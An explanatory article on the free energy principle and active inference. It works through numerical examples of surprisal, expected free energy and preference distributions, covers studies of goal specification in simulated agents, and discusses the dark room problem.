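# Goals and Norms of Agents under the Free Energy Principle

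## What does the free energy principle say?

The free energy principle is a mathematical account of systems that keep themselves distinct from their surroundings. The usual examples are cells, animals and brains, but in its most general form the principle covers anything an observer can tell apart from its surroundings. According to the principle, one can describe every such system as minimising variational free energy, which measures how badly a set of beliefs, together with a model of the world, fits what the system senses. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, introduced the idea in the 2000s as a theory of the brain. Active inference, the family of models that grew out of it, uses the same mathematics to simulate and build agents that perceive, plan and act.

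People often shorten the free energy principle to the claim that living things minimise surprise. A system can minimise a quantity without wanting anything, as a ball minimises its potential energy when it rolls into a hollow. The short version may seem to suggest that an animal wants its predictions to come true, or at least wants to avoid disturbance. But it leaves open whether a system that minimises surprise wants anything, and whether the principle supplies any sense in which the system should do one thing and not another. The answers depend largely on what "surprise" and "minimise" mean in the mathematics.

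### From the cortex to every "thing"

*A theory of cortical responses* (Friston, 2005) started from the problem that sensory input is ambiguous. When one object hides part of another, the brain cannot recover the hidden part from the image alone, so it has to use prior knowledge of what tends to cause what. Friston took up the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz's idea that perception is unconscious inference. He proposed that the brain finds the most likely causes of its input by minimising free energy, and that it learns by adjusting the connections between neurons to minimise the same quantity over many inputs. The theory covered only perception and learning in the brain, and it hardly needed the idea of a goal.

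Over the following years, Friston and others extended the principle to action and to living things in general. Their early argument was roughly that a system that failed to keep its free energy down would drift through ever more varied states until it fell apart, so anything alive must keep it down. In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) conceded that this was somewhat tautological and reversed it, arguing that any system that exists "will appear to minimize free energy". The word "appear" makes this a claim about how an observer can describe a system that already exists. In *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, Friston (2019) then attempted what he called, tongue in cheek, a theory of every "thing", where a thing is whatever can be separated statistically from everything else. Mathematics that had been used to describe the visual cortex was now meant to apply to everything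 from particles to planets.

### Surprisal and free energy

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability of an outcome, −ln p(o). A certain outcome has a surprisal of zero. An outcome with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and surprisal grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. McGregor, Baltieri and Buckley (2015), in *A Minimal Active Inference Agent*, warn against confusing surprisal with the psychological state of surprise. A person who has prepared for an unlikely result may not feel surprised when it happens, though its surprisal is high.

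The probability in this definition comes from a generative model, which is a probability model of how hidden causes produce observations. Suppose an animal is either in sun or in shade and can feel only warm or cool. In its model, sun and shade each have a prior probability of 0.5, and the animal feels warm with probability 0.9 in sun and 0.2 in shade. The probability of feeling warm is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, so the surprisal of feeling warm is −ln 0.55 = 0.598 nats. Once the animal feels warm, Bayes' rule gives an updated probability, called the posterior, of 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.818 that it is in the sun.

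With two hidden states anyone can do this sum on paper. Larger models are another matter. The engineer de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, gives the case of a model with 80 parameters, each with ten possible values. To work out the surprisal of an observation exactly, one would have to add up 10 to the power of 80 terms, about as many as there are electrons in the universe. No brain or computer can do that, so statisticians use a substitute that they can compute. They pick a trial belief, q, about the hidden causes s and score it by its variational free energy:

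F = Σ q(s) ln [ q(s) / p(o, s) ]

Here p(o, s) is the probability that the generative model gives to the observation and the hidden cause together. A line of algebra splits F into two parts:

F = KL[ q(s) || p(s | o) ] − ln p(o)

The last term is the surprisal. The other is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another: KL[q || p] = Σ q ln(q / p). It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Free energy is therefore never smaller than surprisal, and it equals surprisal exactly when the trial belief is the Bayesian posterior. In machine learning, negative free energy is called the evidence lower bound.

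The animal's figures show how the two parts behave, with every value rounded to three places.

| The animal feels | Its belief that it is in the sun | KL divergence from the posterior | Surprisal | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| warm | 0.5 | 0.260 | 0.598 | 0.857 |
| warm | 0.99 | 0.160 | 0.598 | 0.758 |
| warm | 0.818 | 0 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| cool | 0.818 | 1.345 | 0.799 | 2.144 |
| cool | 0.111 | 0 | 0.799 | 0.799 |

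Suppose the animal feels warm but has not yet drawn any conclusion, so its belief is still 50/50. Its free energy is 0.857. As its belief shifts towards sun, free energy falls, reaching a minimum of 0.598 when the probability it assigns to sun is 0.818. If the animal grows more confident than that, free energy rises again, because the evidence does not support so much confidence. The minimum equals the surprisal of feeling warm. Perception can close the gap between free energy and surprisal, but it cannot lower the surprisal itself, because the animal has already felt the warmth.

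Action can change the observation. Suppose the animal believes with probability 0.818 that it is in the sun, and then its skin turns cool. Its free energy rises to 2.144. It can conclude that it is probably in shade, which lowers free energy to 0.799. Or it can keep its belief and move until it feels warm again, which returns free energy to 0.598. McGregor and colleagues use a rearrangement of the formula that makes the role of action easier to see. Free energy equals complexity (how far the belief has moved from the prior) minus accuracy (how well the belief predicts the sensation). Moving leaves complexity at 0.219 and lowers free energy only by increasing accuracy.

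Active inference models also use a quantity that the example leaves out, called expected free energy, because an animal choosing where to go next has no observation yet to score. Expected free energy compares a plan's likely outcomes with a preference distribution over outcomes.

The name "free energy" comes from physics, where a formula of the same form subtracts an entropy from an energy. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, state that variational free energy is a different kind of quantity from the free energy of statistical mechanics. An animal that lowers its variational free energy does not thereby use fewer calories.

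The table gives a partial answer to the question about wanting. Warmth had a lower surprisal than cold, 0.598 against 0.799, only because the model made warmth slightly more probable. If the model instead has the animal in the sun nine times out of ten, as a basking lizard's might, feeling warm has a surprisal of 0.186 and feeling cold 1.772. If the model has it in the shade nine times out of ten, like a woodlouse's, the order reverses, with 1.309 for warm and 0.315 for cold. Both animals minimise surprisal, but the lizard moves towards warmth and the woodlouse towards cold. The instruction "minimise surprisal" therefore doesn't specify an outcome without a model. If anything here counts as a want, it is in the model's probabilities.

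### The boundary of a thing

So far we have assumed that the animal has a model. Under the free energy principle, we can go further and attribute a model and a set of beliefs to any system with a certain kind of boundary, based on its physics. This boundary, called a Markov blanket, is a set of states that makes the inside of the system statistically independent of the outside once we know the blanket's state. For example, if you knew everything about the animal's skin sensors and muscles, you would learn nothing more about its brain from a weather report. The inside and outside still affect each other, but only through the blanket.

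The blanket consists of sensory states and active states. External states influence the sensory states, and internal states influence the active states, through which the system acts on the world. In his 2013 paper, Friston assigns a single cell's sensory states to its membrane and its active states to the filaments of the cell's skeleton just beneath the membrane. He argues that a candle flame has no Markov blanket, because gas streaming off its surface destroys any pattern of interactions almost as soon as it forms.

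The rest of the derivation, as De Vries sets it out, needs three assumptions. The first is that the states of the system and its environment change by a regular flow plus random noise. The second is that the long-run probability of finding them in any given state stays constant, which is called a steady state. The third is that there is a Markov blanket. Given all three, the internal and active states tend to move towards states that are more probable in the long run, though they may circle on the way. The 2013 paper compares this route to a winding mountain path. Since a more probable state is by definition one with lower surprisal, the system moves as if to reduce its surprisal.

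Beliefs enter the argument only at the next step, where the theorist treats each internal state as encoding a probability distribution over external states, much as a thermometer's reading might stand for an estimate of the temperature plus a margin of error. The theorist can then write the same motion as a descent on free energy and interpret it as inference. De Vries says plainly that the dynamics do not force this step, and Friston and colleagues likewise present it as something one can define by stipulation. They also use the steady-state probabilities as the generative model, so that how often a system occupies a state is also treated as how strongly it "expects" to be there. The two may well coincide for the lizard, since a lizard that has evolved to bask will usually be found basking. But frequency and expectation are different ideas, and anyone who argues from frequency to expectation,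 and then from expectation to desire, has to justify both steps.

The literature now calls this whole picture "self-evidencing", a term from the philosopher Jakob Hohwy. His paper *The self-evidencing brain* argues that a brain that works by minimising prediction error is essentially gathering evidence for its own model. Statisticians judge a model by the probability it gives to the data, which they call the model evidence. De Vries illustrates this with seven coin tosses, four of them heads. A model that makes it nearly certain that the coin favours tails gives this sequence a probability of 0.00046, while a model with weaker assumptions about the coin gives it 0.0048, so the second has about ten times the evidence. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the model evidence, so lowering surprisal raises the evidence.

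Unlike the statistician, who compares models against fixed data, a self-evidencing agent can also keep its model and seek out data that fit it, as the lizard does when it returns to its warm rock. This raises the evidence for the model "I am a creature that lives in the sun" without showing that the model is sound in any further sense.

Writers on the principle use "self-evidencing" in more and less demanding senses. In Hohwy's later book, *The Self-Evidencing Agent*, it describes what it is to be a human individual, including perception, decisions and volition. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) says informally that anything that exists "is actively seeking evidence for its existence", and justifies this by noting that the system's motion can be written as a descent on surprisal. On that reading, "seeking" means tending to move towards probable states. *Active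 inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) treats "value" similarly, saying that minimising surprise corresponds to maximising the value of a creature's or particle's state. In this usage, a valuable state is a probable one. These definitions are legitimate, but they make it easy to conclude that a particle has values in the sense that a person does, which the derivation does not show.

### Principle, process theory and modelling method

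People casually use the term "free energy principle" for three different things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

The principle itself is the mathematical result. Friston and colleagues call it almost tautological and say that, as mathematics, it cannot be falsified. It describes what things must do if they exist, whereas many biological theories describe what things must do in order to exist. Friston and colleagues compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which can be used to calculate the path of a particular ball but does not tell anyone how to throw one. Philosophers disagree about whether a principle of this kind explains anything.

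A process theory is a testable hypothesis about how a particular system, such as a brain, minimises its free energy. The best-known example is predictive coding, the mechanism in Friston's 2005 paper. Each level of the cortex sends a prediction to the level below. Cells there compare the prediction with the input they have received and send the error back up, and the upper level revises its estimate to make the error as small as it can. Laboratory experiments can test this theory. For instance, upward connections in the hierarchy should work differently from downward ones, and the brain's electrical response to a stimulus should weaken as the brain learns to predict it. Contrary results would count against predictive coding but not against the free energy principle, which implies a Bayesian brain without specifying how it works. *Bayesian brain computing and the free-energy principle* (Lu,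 2024), an interview with Friston, notes that many schemes could implement such a brain.

In active inference modelling, a researcher writes down a specific generative model and has a simulated agent minimise free energy under it. McGregor and colleagues built a minimal agent that lives on a ring of cells, where the concentration of a chemical falls with distance from a source. The agent has one sensor, which reads high or low, and one motor, with which it tries to move one way or the other round the ring. The researchers gave it a "desire" to be at a particular spot, which they said they chose arbitrarily. They also remarked that nothing in the equations was "agentive", since the same equations describe any two systems that influence each other. When such an agent heads for its spot, it shows that the method can produce goal-directed behaviour, but it doesn't show that the goal follows from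 the free energy principle, because the researchers chose the goal themselves.

### Three senses of "norm"

Papers in this field use the word "normative" somewhat loosely. Friston and colleagues say that the principle gives "a normative account" of self-organisation, by which they mean optimal design and decision-making in the Bayesian sense. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), a paper on product design, calls active inference a normative framework because it makes claims about the form that adaptive behaviour must take, whatever the system is made of. A moral philosopher would expect the word to mean something else. These uses involve at least three kinds of standard.

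One is a standard for belief. Given the animal's model and the warmth on its skin, Bayes' rule requires it to assign sun a probability of 0.818. If it stays at 0.5, its shortfall, measured by the KL divergence, is 0.260 nats. The mathematics fully specifies this standard, but only relative to the model. If the sun in fact shines on the animal's patch one time in ten, someone who knew that would put the probability of sun at 0.333 given the same warmth, and the animal's 0.818 would be correctly inferred from an inaccurate model.

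A standard for action concerns what the agent should do. According to the lizard's model, crawling back to the rock is better than staying in the shade because it leads to lower surprisal. The woodlouse has a different model, under which the same behaviour would count as doing badly. The "must" in the product-design paper also expresses a standard for action, and it is conditional: behaviour must take this form if it is to be adaptive. Whether the lizard has any reason to follow its standard, or merely tends to move as the standard describes, is a harder question than the one about belief.

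A moral standard concerns what agents owe to one another and which ends deserve pursuit. Suppose a smaller animal is lying in the only sunny patch. The larger animal may drive it off or wait until it leaves. Either way, the larger animal ends up feeling warm, with the same surprisal of 0.598, so a free energy computed over warm and cool does not distinguish the two actions. A modeller could extend the model so that the smaller animal's distress counts as an improbable outcome, and the larger animal would then tend to avoid causing it, but the moral standard would come from the modeller.

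## How is a goal written into an active inference agent?

For the lizard and the woodlouse, the same probabilities described where the animal was likely to be and determined where it would go. An animal that plans has to keep these two functions separate. A lizard that wakes in the shade needs to forecast where each route will take it, and if its preference for warmth biased that forecast towards sunny places, it would confidently go the wrong way. Active inference models of planning therefore have a second distribution for the goal, the preference distribution P*, which gives high probability to whatever the agent is supposed to want.

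### Scoring a plan

A plan, which the literature calls a policy, is a sequence of actions. For each plan on a list of candidates, the agent uses its model of how actions change the world to work out which hidden states it would probably reach, and then which observations those states would probably produce. It gives each plan a score, the expected free energy G, and turns the scores into probabilities. Four possible actions over four moves already make 256 plans, so larger models need a way to shorten the list. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* describes a rule under which the agent stops evaluating a plan once its score is much worse than the best one so far.

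In its most common form, the score is:

G(plan) = KL[ Q(o | plan) || P*(o) ] + Σ Q(s | plan) H[ p(o | s) ]

Q(s | plan) and Q(o | plan) are the agent's predictions of states and observations if it follows the plan. The first term, risk, is the KL divergence of the predicted observations from the preferred ones, so it is zero when the agent expects exactly the mix of outcomes that P* describes. In the second term, ambiguity, H is the entropy of the observations in a given state, or their average surprisal. It is high when a state produces unpredictable observations. Plans with lower G are better. Some versions of G add terms that reward learning, but P* supplies the goal in every version. Researchers dispute whether G follows from the free energy principle.

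The probability of a plan is proportional to exp(−G), so a plan with a lower score is more probable.

The animal from the earlier example feels warm with probability 0.9 in the sun and 0.2 in the shade, and otherwise feels cold. It can plan to go to the sun or stay in the shade, and either plan is certain to succeed. We first set P*(warm) = 0.9 and P*(cold) = 0.1. If the animal goes to the sun, the sensations it predicts match P* exactly, so the risk is zero. The ambiguity is 0.325 nats, because even in the sun the animal feels cold one time in ten. If it stays in the shade, the risk is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) = 1.363 nats and the ambiguity is 0.500 nats. The lower half of the table shows the results with the two preferences swapped.

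| Preference | Plan | Risk | Ambiguity | G | Probability of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P*(warm) = 0.9 | go to the sun | 0 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.82 |
| P*(warm) = 0.9 | stay in the shade | 1.363 | 0.500 | 1.863 | 0.18 |
| P*(cold) = 0.9 | go to the sun | 1.758 | 0.325 | 2.083 | 0.18 |
| P*(cold) = 0.9 | stay in the shade | 0.044 | 0.500 | 0.545 | 0.82 |

With the first preference the animal chooses the sun with probability 0.82, and with the second it chooses the shade with probability 0.82. Only the preference has changed. The animal has the same skin and the same beliefs about what sun and shade feel like, and it uses the same formula. The ambiguity column is identical in both halves because P* does not appear in that term. An observer who knew everything about this animal except P* could not predict which option it was more likely to choose.

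The animal does not always choose its favoured plan, because converting scores to probabilities leaves some probability for the worse plan. Modellers can adjust this by multiplying G by a constant before taking the exponential. If the constant is 3, the probability of the favoured plan rises from 0.82 to 0.99. Many implementations take the most probable action instead of sampling, so under the first preference the animal would always go to the sun.

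### Keeping the goal out of the forecast

Papers often use P(o) for both the observations an agent expects and the observations it prefers. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is inconsistent, because an agent's expectations should change as it gathers evidence, while its preferences usually stay fixed for a whole run. The paper calls the distribution over expected observations the "forecast" distribution and the one over preferred observations the "target" distribution.

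Merging the two also causes a practical problem. Suppose we write the preference for warmth directly into the animal's model of the future by multiplying the two sets of probabilities. The model gives warm a probability of 0.2 if the animal stays in the shade, and P* gives warm 0.9, so the product is 0.18. For cold, the product is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Rescaled to add up to one, these products give warm a probability of 0.69. The animal would then overestimate its chance of feeling warm in the shade, which is really only 0.2, and would have less reason to move.

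This is a small case of what planning researchers call optimistic inference. In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) show that an agent which minimises ordinary variational free energy under a model with preferences built in does not plan properly, because its beliefs can settle on lucky outcomes that none of its actions would bring about. They add one correction that penalises plans which rely on luck and another that gives the agent an interest in information. In three simulated grid worlds, agents with both corrections did better than agents that lacked either. The procedure behind the table avoids the problem more simply, because the animal makes its forecast first and uses P* only to score the result.

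*Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026), which applies active inference to choosing experiments, makes the substitution openly. It starts with a formula that contains a predictive distribution and replaces that distribution with a "normative, preference distribution", P*, because a prediction describes what would happen but not what to pursue. "Normative" here means that P* sets a standard for action, by which one plan can be better than another. But the modeller makes the substitution, and the formula works equally well with any P* they choose.

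### Places and sensations

So far the animal's preference has been about what it feels. A modeller can also define P* over hidden states, so that the animal prefers to be in the sun, whatever that feels like. If someone installs a heat lamp in the shade, a lizard that prefers warmth can stop under it, but one that prefers the sun has to keep going if it can tell the lamp from the sun.

When preferences are over states, risk becomes the KL divergence of the predicted distribution over states from the preferred one. If P*(sun) = 0.9, going to the sun has a risk of 0.105 and an ambiguity of 0.325, for a total of 0.430. Staying in the shade has a risk of 2.303 and an ambiguity of 0.500, for a total of 2.803. The animal therefore chooses the sun with probability 0.91.

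To translate this preference into one about sensations, we calculate how often an animal that spent nine tenths of its time in the sun would feel warm, which is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. Scoring the plans with P*(warm) = 0.83 gives 0.345 for the sun and 1.455 for the shade, so the probability of choosing the sun is only 0.75. Although the translation is faithful, the animal is less likely to choose the sun than before. This is because the shade sometimes feels warm, which counts in its favour only when the preference is over sensations rather than states.

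*Active inference on discrete state-spaces* states that risk over states equals risk over observations plus a divergence. This divergence measures how far the agent's conclusions about the state after an observation would differ from those implied by the preferred distribution. The paper treats the divergence as close to zero when it replaces one risk with the other. In the shade it is 1.348 nats, more than the risk over observations, so the approximation would be poor for this animal.

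Translating a preference over observations into one over states can also fail. The preference P*(cold) = 0.9 has no counterpart over states, because even an animal that never leaves the shade feels cold only 80% of the time. Solving the equation anyway gives the sun a probability of about −0.14, which is meaningless. Champion and colleagues prove the general point with an example in which two states produce an observation with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the agent wants that observation with probability 0.8. The matching "probabilities" for the states are 2 and −1.

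A modeller can still calculate G for such a preference, as the table does. But Champion and colleagues find that the four algebraic forms of G in the literature all follow from a single definition only if the preferences are compatible with the way states produce observations. The literature switches between these forms as if they were always interchangeable. A modeller who chooses an incompatible preference has to state which form the agent uses, because the choice of form may change what the agent does.

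### Rewards as preferred observations

Engineers more often specify goals through reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise a numerical reward from its environment. Active inference has no separate reward signal. Sajid, Ball and colleagues' *Active inference* (2019) treats reward as one more observation, which the agent may prefer just as it may prefer warmth.

Nuijten and colleagues convert rewards into preferences by setting the preferred probability of an outcome, P*, proportional to exp(R), where R is the outcome's reward. A reward of 2.197 for feeling warm and 0 for feeling cold gives P*(warm) = 0.9, the preference in the top half of the table. Adding the same amount to both rewards leaves P* unchanged, because it depends only on the difference between them. Doubling that difference raises P*(warm) to 0.988, and the animal then goes to the sun with probability 0.96.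 Whether P* can express every goal that a utility function can is a harder question.

Sajid and colleagues argue that the reward attached to an outcome is a feature of the creature that observes it, not of its environment. In *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022) draw the engineering consequence that a reinforcement learning environment has to supply its own reward signal, whereas an active inference agent carries its preferences with it and would pursue them anywhere. This is a real difference in design, because an agent with P*(warm) = 0.9 keeps looking for warmth when we move it to a new island, even if nobody has placed rewards there.

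*Multi-Agent Digital Twins for Strategic Decision-Making using Active Inference* (2026) leaves out the reward variable and expresses the agent's goals as a distribution over future observations, which can vary over time as objectives change. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) says that the desired distribution "plays the role of the reward function". In both cases, somebody still has to choose the agent's goals by deciding what the distribution favours.

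An agent can learn a lot for itself while its goal stays fixed from outside. *Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* (Torzoni, Maisto and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of a one-metre aluminium beam and an agent that could place a one-kilogram load at any of ten positions along it. From time to time the beam's supports changed at random, so that it was clamped at the left end, the right end or both. The agent had only three noisy sensors and began with no knowledge of how their readings related to the state of the beam. It learned this by moving the load and watching the sensors. The researchers wrote its goal, to bend the beam as far as possible, into its preferences over the sensor readings.

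In a second simulation, Torzoni and colleagues used the same core settings for an agent whose task was to reduce vibration. This comparison is less controlled than the swap in the table, because the mechanical system, sensors and available actions changed along with the goal. Still, the same method served both an agent that tries to deform a structure and one that tries to keep a structure steady.

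### One goal, four preference distributions

The same goal can be written into an agent in several ways. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, noted that researchers had paid hardly any attention to this choice, and tested what difference it makes. Their simulated agents move on a three-by-three grid. Each starts in the top left corner and has to reach the bottom right, with no obstacles. An episode has five time steps, which allows four moves, each up, down, left or right. Six of the 256 possible plans reach the goal, one for each order of two moves down and two moves right.

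The agents can see which tile they are on, so their preferences are over states and ambiguity plays no part. At the start they don't know what their actions do, and they must learn this across episodes. They also have no record of their past moves and must infer them from what they have seen.

The researchers varied P* in two ways. First, they made the preference either hard, with nearly all the probability on one tile, or soft, with the probability spread out and higher on tiles fewer moves from the target. Second, they gave agents either a single P* for the whole episode, centred on the final goal, or a different P* for each time step, which marked out a route tile by tile. The paper calls these intermediate goals "goal shaping". Ten agents of each of the four kinds played 200 episodes each.

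| | With intermediate goals | With the final goal only |
|---|---|---|
| Hard preference | All ten agents reach the goal in every episode from episode 8 onwards | Agents reach the goal 14.2% of the time |
| Soft preference | The main learning is over by about episode 17, but success falls below 100% in several later episodes | Agents reach the goal 15% of the time |

The figures in the last column appear to measure the share of time steps the agents spent at the goal, which would mean they aren't directly comparable with the 100%. Torresan and colleagues call them percentages of time and refer the reader to maps of how often the agents occupied each tile. An agent needs four moves to reach the corner, so it can be there in at most one time step out of five, and a perfect agent would score 20%. On that reading, 15% means that the soft-preference agents succeeded in about 75% of episodes, and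 14.2% means that the hard-preference agents succeeded in about 71%. This fits the paper's learning curves, in which at least 60% of these agents reach the goal in most episodes after a sharp drop at around episode 50. The advantage of soft over hard preferences is small, and it comes from groups of ten agents in one very simple world.

The agents without intermediate goals kept making mistakes because of the risk term. This term is a KL divergence, which is large when the agent is sure it will be somewhere other than the preferred tile, and more moderate when it has no idea where it will be. For example, if a hard P* gives the goal tile a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight tiles 0.01, a time step that the agent is sure to spend on the goal adds 0.083 to the risk. A step that it is sure to spend on any other tile adds 4.605. If it thinks all nine tiles are equally likely, the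 step adds 1.906.

The risk is summed over the four moves. An agent that knows a successful route is sure to be on the wrong tile for three steps and on the right one for the last, which gives a total of 13.9. A plan it has hardly tried, and whose result it cannot predict, has a lower total risk of 7.6, although it may lead nowhere near the goal. Intermediate goals remove this anomaly, because the agent on the known route is then on the preferred tile at every step and its total is 0.33. These figures are only an illustration, but they follow the explanation in the paper, where some failing plans did become more probable than the successful ones.

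These agents succeeded because, before each move, they added up the probabilities of all the plans that recommended each action and took the action with the largest total, instead of following the single most probable plan. The six successful plans all begin with a move down or to the right, so together they could outweigh a failing plan that was more probable than any one of them. The agents went wrong when the failing plans had too much combined probability.

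The layout also seems to matter. In *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025), an earlier study of the same kind of agent, ten agents on the same grid all reached the goal in episode 38, but their success rate then fell, in some episodes to less than half. In a T-shaped maze, where the agents preferred the end of the left arm, ten such agents succeeded in every episode from episode 36 to the end of the run.

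Agents with intermediate goals settled on one route and stayed on it, so they learned less about what their actions do elsewhere on the grid. Agents with only the final goal made more mistakes but found all six routes, and their learned model covered more of the environment. Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents might cope better if something blocked one of the paths, which is plausible, but the experiment had no blocked paths. For the most successful group, the researchers had worked out a route in advance and written it into P*, one tile per time step, so the agents only had to find the actions that matched it. This method would not work in an environment too complicated for anyone to plan the route beforehand.

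Torresan and colleagues conclude that choosing P* amounts to designing a reward function. Hard preferences correspond to sparse rewards, soft preferences to dense rewards, and intermediate goals to the extra rewards that engineers add to speed up learning. They note that larger active inference systems commonly take the reward signal from an existing reinforcement learning environment and mark high rewards as preferred observations. They also note that a modeller generally has to specify the preference distribution in advance, because active inference agents, apart from a few designed to learn their preferences, cannot work out what they should do. The agents on the grid learned what every action did and which routes led to the corner, but they could not have learned from this that the corner was their goal.

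## Why would an agent that avoids surprise leave a dark room?

An animal sitting in a dark, silent, empty room can predict its sensations almost perfectly, because each moment is like the one before. If animals act only to avoid surprise, it seems they should find such a room and stay there until they starve, but hardly any do. Philosophers and psychologists call this the dark room problem, and Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024) describe it as the main intuition behind the view that a theory of motivation must include desires.

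Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, traces the idea to a 1992 remark by David Mumford, who likened perfect prediction to Nirvana. Mumford was describing the cortex, but critics later turned his remark into an objection. The objection challenges the stronger claim that avoiding surprise is the only motive an animal needs. It doesn't apply to the grid agents in the last section, because their modellers gave them a P* that favoured a particular tile.

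Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, separate two questions that the objection combines: why avoiding surprise doesn't send animals into dark rooms, and why it would ever make them explore. The questions need different answers because an animal could find darkness intolerable and still have no interest in anything new.

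### Surprise relative to a model

The standard answer comes from *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012), a paper written as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Chris Thornton) and a philosopher (Andy Clark). Friston argues that the objection confuses the entropy of an animal's sensations with their average surprisal. Entropy measures how much the sensations vary, and a dark room makes it as low as possible. But the principle concerns average surprisal, which depends on the animal's model as well as its sensations.

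Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and divides the other 0.99 equally among ten daylight scenes. In the dark room nothing varies, so the entropy is zero, but every moment of darkness has a surprisal of 4.605 nats. Outdoors, where the ten scenes are equally frequent, the entropy is 2.303 nats and the average surprisal is 2.313 nats, so the animal lowers its surprisal by leaving. An animal adapted to caves would do better to stay, and Friston points out that such animals exist. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has restated the objection in a recent book. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review, gives the same reply.

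The reply shows that an agent can avoid surprise and still leave the room, but Thornton thinks it has a serious drawback. If we may attribute any model we like to an animal, whatever it does will count as avoiding surprise, and the hypothesis is true by definition. Restricting the models gives the hypothesis content, but it then predicts very stupid behaviour. Thornton imagines four camera robots at a football match, all of which minimise surprise but calculate probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in the corner of the picture, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view, and another does nothing. The third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

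Friston answers that natural selection, or the robots' designer, would pick the model with the lowest average free energy for the environment. He accepts that this involves a tautology and compares it to the one in natural selection, where creatures exist because they are fit and count as fit because they exist. Clark objects that someone must first specify the environment and the period to average over, and that many species share a wood without any one being the optimal inhabitant.

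The animal above averages 2.313 nats of surprisal outdoors, while a cave animal whose model gives darkness a probability of 0.99 averages 0.010 nats in its cave. If we compare models by average surprisal alone, the dark room is better after all. Friston avoids this result by comparing only models for the same environment, but then how the animal should live depends in large part on its environment.

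### Predicting hunger

Hunger alone would not drive a surprise-avoiding animal out of a dark room, because hunger there is easy to predict: it simply gets worse. As Klein puts it, "predicting hunger is not the same as being motivated by it". Hunger would surprise the animal only if it expected to be well fed and kept expecting this despite growing evidence that it was not.

Ordinary learning would weaken the animal's reason to leave. Suppose the animal above learns by counting, and its model rests on 100 remembered moments, one of them dark. After 900 more moments in the room, it remembers 901 dark moments out of 1,000, and the surprisal of darkness has fallen from 4.605 nats to 0.104 without the animal moving. A mismatch between a prediction and the world can always be reduced by changing the prediction, so a theory that explains action by prediction has to explain why a thirsty animal drinks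 instead of ceasing to predict that it will drink.

One answer is that evidence cannot revise some predictions, such as "I drink when I am thirsty". Klein replies that people do forgo water when it is unsafe, during a religious fast or on hunger strike, and they seem to revise this kind of prediction when they do. One could write all the exceptions into the prediction, but nobody is born knowing the rules of a fast. And a prediction with enough exceptions would describe what people do without explaining why they do it.

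Klein concludes that solutions which rely on predictive coding, the process theory from the first section, either don't fit the facts or require computations that no brain could carry out. He compares a brain governed by a single simple principle to a universal Turing machine, which can compute anything computable. Such a machine can have very few parts, but then its inputs need a very complicated encoding. Similarly, a theory can reduce motivation to prediction but leave all the complexity in the predictions.

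Klein thinks the free energy principle might escape this verdict, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false of real animals. For example, he notes that an animal can exist without being well adapted. A change in the environment can make it sterile without shortening its life, and the principle barely addresses reproduction. Friston would probably accept part of this, since he also denies that the principle describes a mechanism. Klein allows that real animals may have many kinds of motivational states, all consistent with the principle. If so, the principle does not imply that an animal's only motive is to avoid surprise.

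In an unpublished letter in *Predictive Processing*, Klein (2020) adds an argument about speed. In predictive coding, the signals that travel up through the brain carry only errors. Someone who opens the front door and sees an elephant has made a very wrong guess about what is there. If the error signal indicates only that the guess was wrong, the brain has to try one guess after another. If the signal carries the full difference between the guess and the elephant, the brain could have sent a description of the elephant just as easily. This is a difficulty for predictive coding as an account of how brains work, but not for the free energy principle, which doesn't require that account.

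### False or trivial?

Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, revived the objection against predictive processing, the broader family of theories on which the mind's basic aim is to minimise prediction error. They compare the reply about models to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's defence of his claim that reinforcement explains all behaviour. When Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves and play music alone, which nobody rewards, Skinner replied that they reinforce themselves. Chomsky answered that this was either false or so flexible that it explained nothing. Sun and Firestone think the same is true of the reply that "we leave because we predict that we will not stay".

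In one of two replies, *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) say that animals make optimistic predictions. A starving animal forages because its body keeps predicting adequate blood sugar, even during a famine. Whether a failed prediction leads to action or to a revised prediction depends on its precision, the confidence the system places in it. In a hunger striker, a political expectation temporarily has higher precision than the body's expectation of food. *Controlled Optimism* adds that once a researcher has specified an organism, its niche and its initial expectations, the theory makes definite predictions about everything else the organism does.

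This explains the hunger striker better than a list of exceptions does, provided researchers can measure precision without first looking at what the person chooses. Van de Cruys and colleagues cite placebo experiments in which researchers varied people's confidence that a treatment would relieve pain, and the relief varied too. Those experiments test the explanation because they manipulate confidence directly, but they concern pain. The letter cites no comparable evidence about giving to charity or going on hunger strike.

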